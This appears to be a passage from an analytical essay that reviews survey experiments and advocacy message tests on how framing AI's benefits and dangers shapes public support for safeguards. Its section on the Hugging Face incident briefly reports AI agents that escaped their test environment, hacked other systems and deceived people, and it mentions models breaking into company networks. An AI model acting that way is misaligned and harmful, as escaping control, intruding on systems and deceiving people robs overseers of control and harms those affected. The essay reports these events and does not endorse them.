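Voters preferred safeguards to both a ban and no rules for companies, which supports the framing's conclusion. But their answers also depended on which options they heard about. Most of those who heard only about a ban and no rules chose the ban. This gives campaigners for a halt a reason to leave safeguards out, and companies a reason to mention them.

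The advocacy group also made its preferred option attractive. It mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control when it described the standards, and it placed all responsibility on users when it described no regulation. An industry group might instead have mentioned higher prices or slower medical research. Eight questions from one organization cannot show how low support would go under a hostile wording. The Annenberg survey, which was not designed for advocacy, confirms that most Americans want more regulation than they have.

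### What one-sided texts do

Polls measure opinion but don't show what changed it. To find that out, researchers run survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers. Most survey experiments on AI have tested hopeful and worrying texts separately.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could save energy and speed up the move away from fossil fuels, others read that AI's energy use rivals that of entire countries, and a control group read neither. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Compared with the control group's average of about 9, the hopeful text raised the rating by about 21 points and the worrying one lowered it by about 29.

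Policy views moved less. On a scale of the same length, the worrying text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points, less than a fifth of its effect on beliefs. The hopeful text lowered that support by about 4 points, though this could have been chance. It also raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, partly because readers had just read praise for AI's energy savings in buildings, which is an argument for that subsidy.

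People who read the worrying text also became about 11 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity and less inclined to use AI. The hopeful text did not make readers more optimistic about that effect, but it did make them more willing to buy AI-equipped appliances and pay for a chatbot. Attributing the text to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference.

Both texts also made readers feel less well informed about AI and the environment. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that respondents had not previously reconciled AI's energy use with its ability to save energy. If so, the texts gave people new information as well as framing the issue, which is a common problem with emphasis frames.

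*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the complaint by Emily Bender and others that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. Its three experiments involved 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

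Headlines about existential risks made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they had run. The third and largest experiment showed no such drop. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

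That is fairly strong evidence against the complaint as it applies to ordinary readers, but weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, whereas a legislative committee that spends its afternoon on extinction has no time left for hiring software. The American state committees had the opposite problem, since they discussed discrimination at length and ignored AI with goals of its own. This kind of distraction depends on agendas and budgets, which these experiments did not measure.

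### A warning that weakened faith in the remedy

Longer warnings can have side effects that matter for the promise-and-peril framing. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 815 people in the United States about AI before and after they read a packet of articles. The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying that a model "thinks", changes readers' views of AI. It made little or no difference. But 97 of the participants instead read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three publications on catastrophic risks. One passage compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons and called for immediate action.

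These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, and they lost confidence that testing can make AI safe. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence for each change with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The data favoured a real change by more than 100,000 to one for views of AI's effect on society, and by about 37 to one for confidence in testing. These ratios do not measure the size of the changes.

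The loss of confidence in testing should worry anyone who uses alarming language to win support for safeguards. The promise-and-peril framing depends on people believing both that AI is dangerous and that somebody can make it safer. A frightening text may strengthen the first belief but weaken the second. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which could account for some of the change. The evidence on whether the packet increased worry about losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though that was close to the packet's subject.

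### What happens when a text combines both

The framing puts promise and peril in one text, and psychologists have studied messages of that general kind since the Second World War. In 1945 Carl Hovland and his colleagues tested two radio talks on American soldiers. Both talks argued that the war with Japan would be long, but one also mentioned reasons to expect a short war. This two-sided talk worked better on men who had expected the war to end soon, while the one-sided talk worked better on men who already expected a long war. In a 1999 review of later experiments, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe found that raising opposing arguments makes a message more persuasive if it answers them and slightly less persuasive if it doesn't.

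Other researchers have studied how people respond to two opposed frames that nobody reconciles. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) summarises this work as showing that competing frames can cancel each other out and lead people towards the middle ground, although not every study has found this.

The promise-and-peril framing presents both the benefits and the dangers of AI, and offers safeguards as an answer to the dangers. One would therefore expect it to leave people with moderate views of AI itself and make them somewhat more supportive of safeguards. It should work best on people who start with strong hopes or fears, because the speaker acknowledges their view before asking them to accept another.

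Bingaman and colleagues tested the claim about moderate views on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group then read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, another read that it could disrupt lives and end humanity, a third read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. The researchers combined answers to three questions, on developing, funding and banning AI, into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support.

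People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41, and those who read neither averaged 2.50. Those who read both averaged 2.55, which falls between the hopeful and frightening averages, as research on competing frames would predict. But only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant. When a combined text leaves opinion unchanged, its two messages may have offset each other, or neither may have had an effect. With sentences this short, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

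Pictures made more difference when they matched the words. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence beside images of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the frightening sentence beside images of killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. An editor's choice of picture may therefore slant a balanced article.

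*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment within a survey of 1,035 Americans, which also included a group that saw competing interpretations. Its subject was much narrower, though, as participants read tweets about AI image generators. Some tweets treated the results as real art, while others expressed artists' concerns or outrage. Neither the tweets nor the two sentences from 2020 included the framing's argument for timely safeguards.

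### The closest test of the framing

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that included most of that argument. In October and early November 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy answered a survey, some of them after reading one of three short speeches by a fictional politician.

In the optimistic speech, the politician said AI and automation would create jobs and raise productivity, and promised to promote them. In the pessimistic one, the politician said they would destroy jobs and enrich "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician described the future as uncertain, mentioned both possibilities, and promised policies to promote the technologies and protect workers. In all three, the politician said the response "will define the character of our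 nation for generations to come".

The balanced speech uses the promise-and-peril framing. In it, a politician describes AI's benefits and harms, suggests that the moment is decisive, and offers to act through a policy meant to secure the benefits and limit the harms. However, the speech concerns only the economy and mentions no catastrophe. The table shows how each speech changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with a control group that read nothing.

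| Answer | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Supports tax credits for innovation | +3.3 | +3.6 | no clear change |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear change |

In the control group, 64 percent already wanted politicians to intervene. The balanced speech raised that share, though by less than the pessimistic speech did. It also raised support for innovation tax credits as much as the optimistic speech did. These results are roughly in line with research on two-sided messages. People accepted both halves of the argument and became a little more favourable to a policy that addressed both.

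The effect averaged four points but varied widely between countries. The balanced speech raised demand for intervention by 8.5 points in Italy, but by only 2.8 points in the United States and 0.3 in Germany, and neither of the smaller figures is distinguishable from zero. The researchers describe their findings as similar across countries, which is fair for some results but not for this one.

The petition results are less encouraging for people who want to mobilize the public. Respondents could choose among an optimistic, a balanced and a pessimistic petition on Change.org, and 45 percent of the control group were willing to sign one. After the balanced speech, that share fell by 3.5 points. Nearly all the loss came from the optimistic petition, which only about 12 percent of the control group had chosen, and the balanced petition did not gain enough supporters to make up for it.

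Uncertainty may explain the drop in willingness to sign the petition better than the politician's promise to deal with both sides of the problem. Such a promise could make a petition seem unnecessary, but the pessimistic speech also contained a promise to act and didn't reduce willingness to sign. Battiston and colleagues found that the drop came mostly from people who had no settled opinion beforehand, who may see less reason to sign after hearing a politician call AI's impact uncertain. If that is right, the framing helps people agree on a moderate policy but makes them less likely to campaign for it.

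Willingness to sign is also a poor measure of action. Although 43 percent of all respondents said they would sign a petition, only about 3 percent did so on the website. About half of those who signed chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't link the signatures to the speeches, so it is unknown whether any speech affected signing.

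Even this experiment can't show which part of the framing had an effect, because all three speeches included both the decisive moment and the politician's promise. A better test would give everyone the same account of benefits and harms and vary only the ending. Some people would read that safeguards can separate the benefits from the harms, others that only a halt would be safe, and others that competition leaves no choice. Comparing the groups would show how much the last four claims persuade people who already accept the first two.

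### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured opinion minutes after people read a text. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between those who had read different speeches. By then Donald Trump had won the American election and Germany's government had collapsed, so respondents had other major political news to think about.

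The follow-up was too small to prove that the balanced speech had no lasting effect. If every group shrank at the same rate, only about 700 of the people who had read that speech took part, and a four-point effect could easily go undetected in a group that size. But the optimistic and pessimistic groups had originally differed by about nine points on whether politicians should intervene. A gap that large should still have been detectable, so most of it had probably disappeared.

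Framing could have a stronger or weaker effect in real debate than in an experiment. People hear the same phrases from politicians, companies and journalists for years, and repetition may have an effect that a single reading can't. But they also hear the opposite frame soon afterwards, and they can ignore a speech that they would have had to read in an experiment. In the follow-up, about 40 percent of respondents said they had read at least one article or blog post about AI or automation. The experiments are therefore better at showing which way a text moves opinion than at predicting where opinion will end up.

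### Which dangers campaigners choose to mention

Organizations that want to change opinion also run their own tests, which need more caution because the testers have a preferred result or a client to advise. The Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilize the public about AI's risks, tested 18 warnings on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four warnings and picked the most and least compelling (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Warnings about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Warnings about existential risk did worst overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth of six.

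This method ranks the warnings, so one has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. It also can't show that the top-ranked warnings lead to action. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought retraining was up to them, and they rarely drew a political conclusion. None of the 18 warnings also mentioned AI's benefits, so the test can't show whether doing so would help.

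The ranking agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that immediate harms worry people more. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction is a poor recruiting theme: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The message test did not examine any of these explanations, and they lead to different advice. Campaigners should stop talking about extinction if the problem is fear of death, but a vivid example might be enough if the problem is unfamiliarity.

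Between 2022 and 2024, the FrameWorks Institute, which advises advocates on how to communicate about social issues, tested definitions, metaphors and explanations of a different danger, bias in AI. The research included survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. One metaphor compared a biased system to a rigged game, whose outcome reflects the favouritism of the people who designed it. In its 2026 recommendations, the institute tells communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms and to explain how people can design AI to reduce bias.

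That advice assumes claim 4, that people can steer AI. It makes sense for bias, since somebody can usually fix the data or stop using the system, but extending it to dangers that the tests did not cover would be risky. One of the definitions that worked best in a pilot survey described AI as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data. It made readers less likely to imagine a conscious machine, as intended. But a reader who thinks of AI as a process for finding patterns will find it hard to understand how a system could break into a company's network, as models had done by 2026.

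### The Hugging Face incident

Campaigners lacked a vivid example until OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in late July 2026 and again in August. Participants took dial tests, turning a dial up or down to show their reaction as they followed a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) treats a script in favour of safety rules as the one to improve and calls a techno-optimistic script the "opposition", so the firm was clearly working for one side.

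The July script argued for worrying about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, which is a problem for company leaders who hope their own alarm will persuade people. For the August script, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of AI agents that had escaped their test environment, hacked others and deceived people. Participants who might have dismissed such a danger as fearmongering now took it seriously, and many were horrified. Some compared the incident to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

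The firm calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figures. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the comparison is not a proper experiment. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the more popular one that AI is dehumanizing, and it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Either change could have made the August script more persuasive. The result still fits the idea that people had resisted warnings of catastrophe mainly because they had no real case to think of. It fits less well with the idea that they can't bear to hear about mortal danger.

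Most participants had not heard of the incident before they arrived, so by August it had probably changed public opinion very little by itself, although it had affected the people who run AI companies. It influenced the participants because somebody told them about it in plain language. Campaigners and journalists who retell it will also choose which lesson to draw, since the same events can be used to argue for testing, to show that one company was reckless, or to argue for a halt.

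Participants in the same groups did not believe many of the optimistic script's claims about rapid progress in health, longevity, food production and the economy, or its claim that AI would solve its own energy problem. Yet 57 percent of the people in the Annenberg survey expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. People may accept a plausible benefit in a particular field and still reject a long list of extraordinary ones. Speakers who want an audience to believe in the promise may need to describe something that has already happened, as the August script did for the peril.

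Participants supported the six policies that Engagious described whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. The policies included government testing, incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. Some conservative men also worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, but most of these men favoured a binding international agreement rather than a race.
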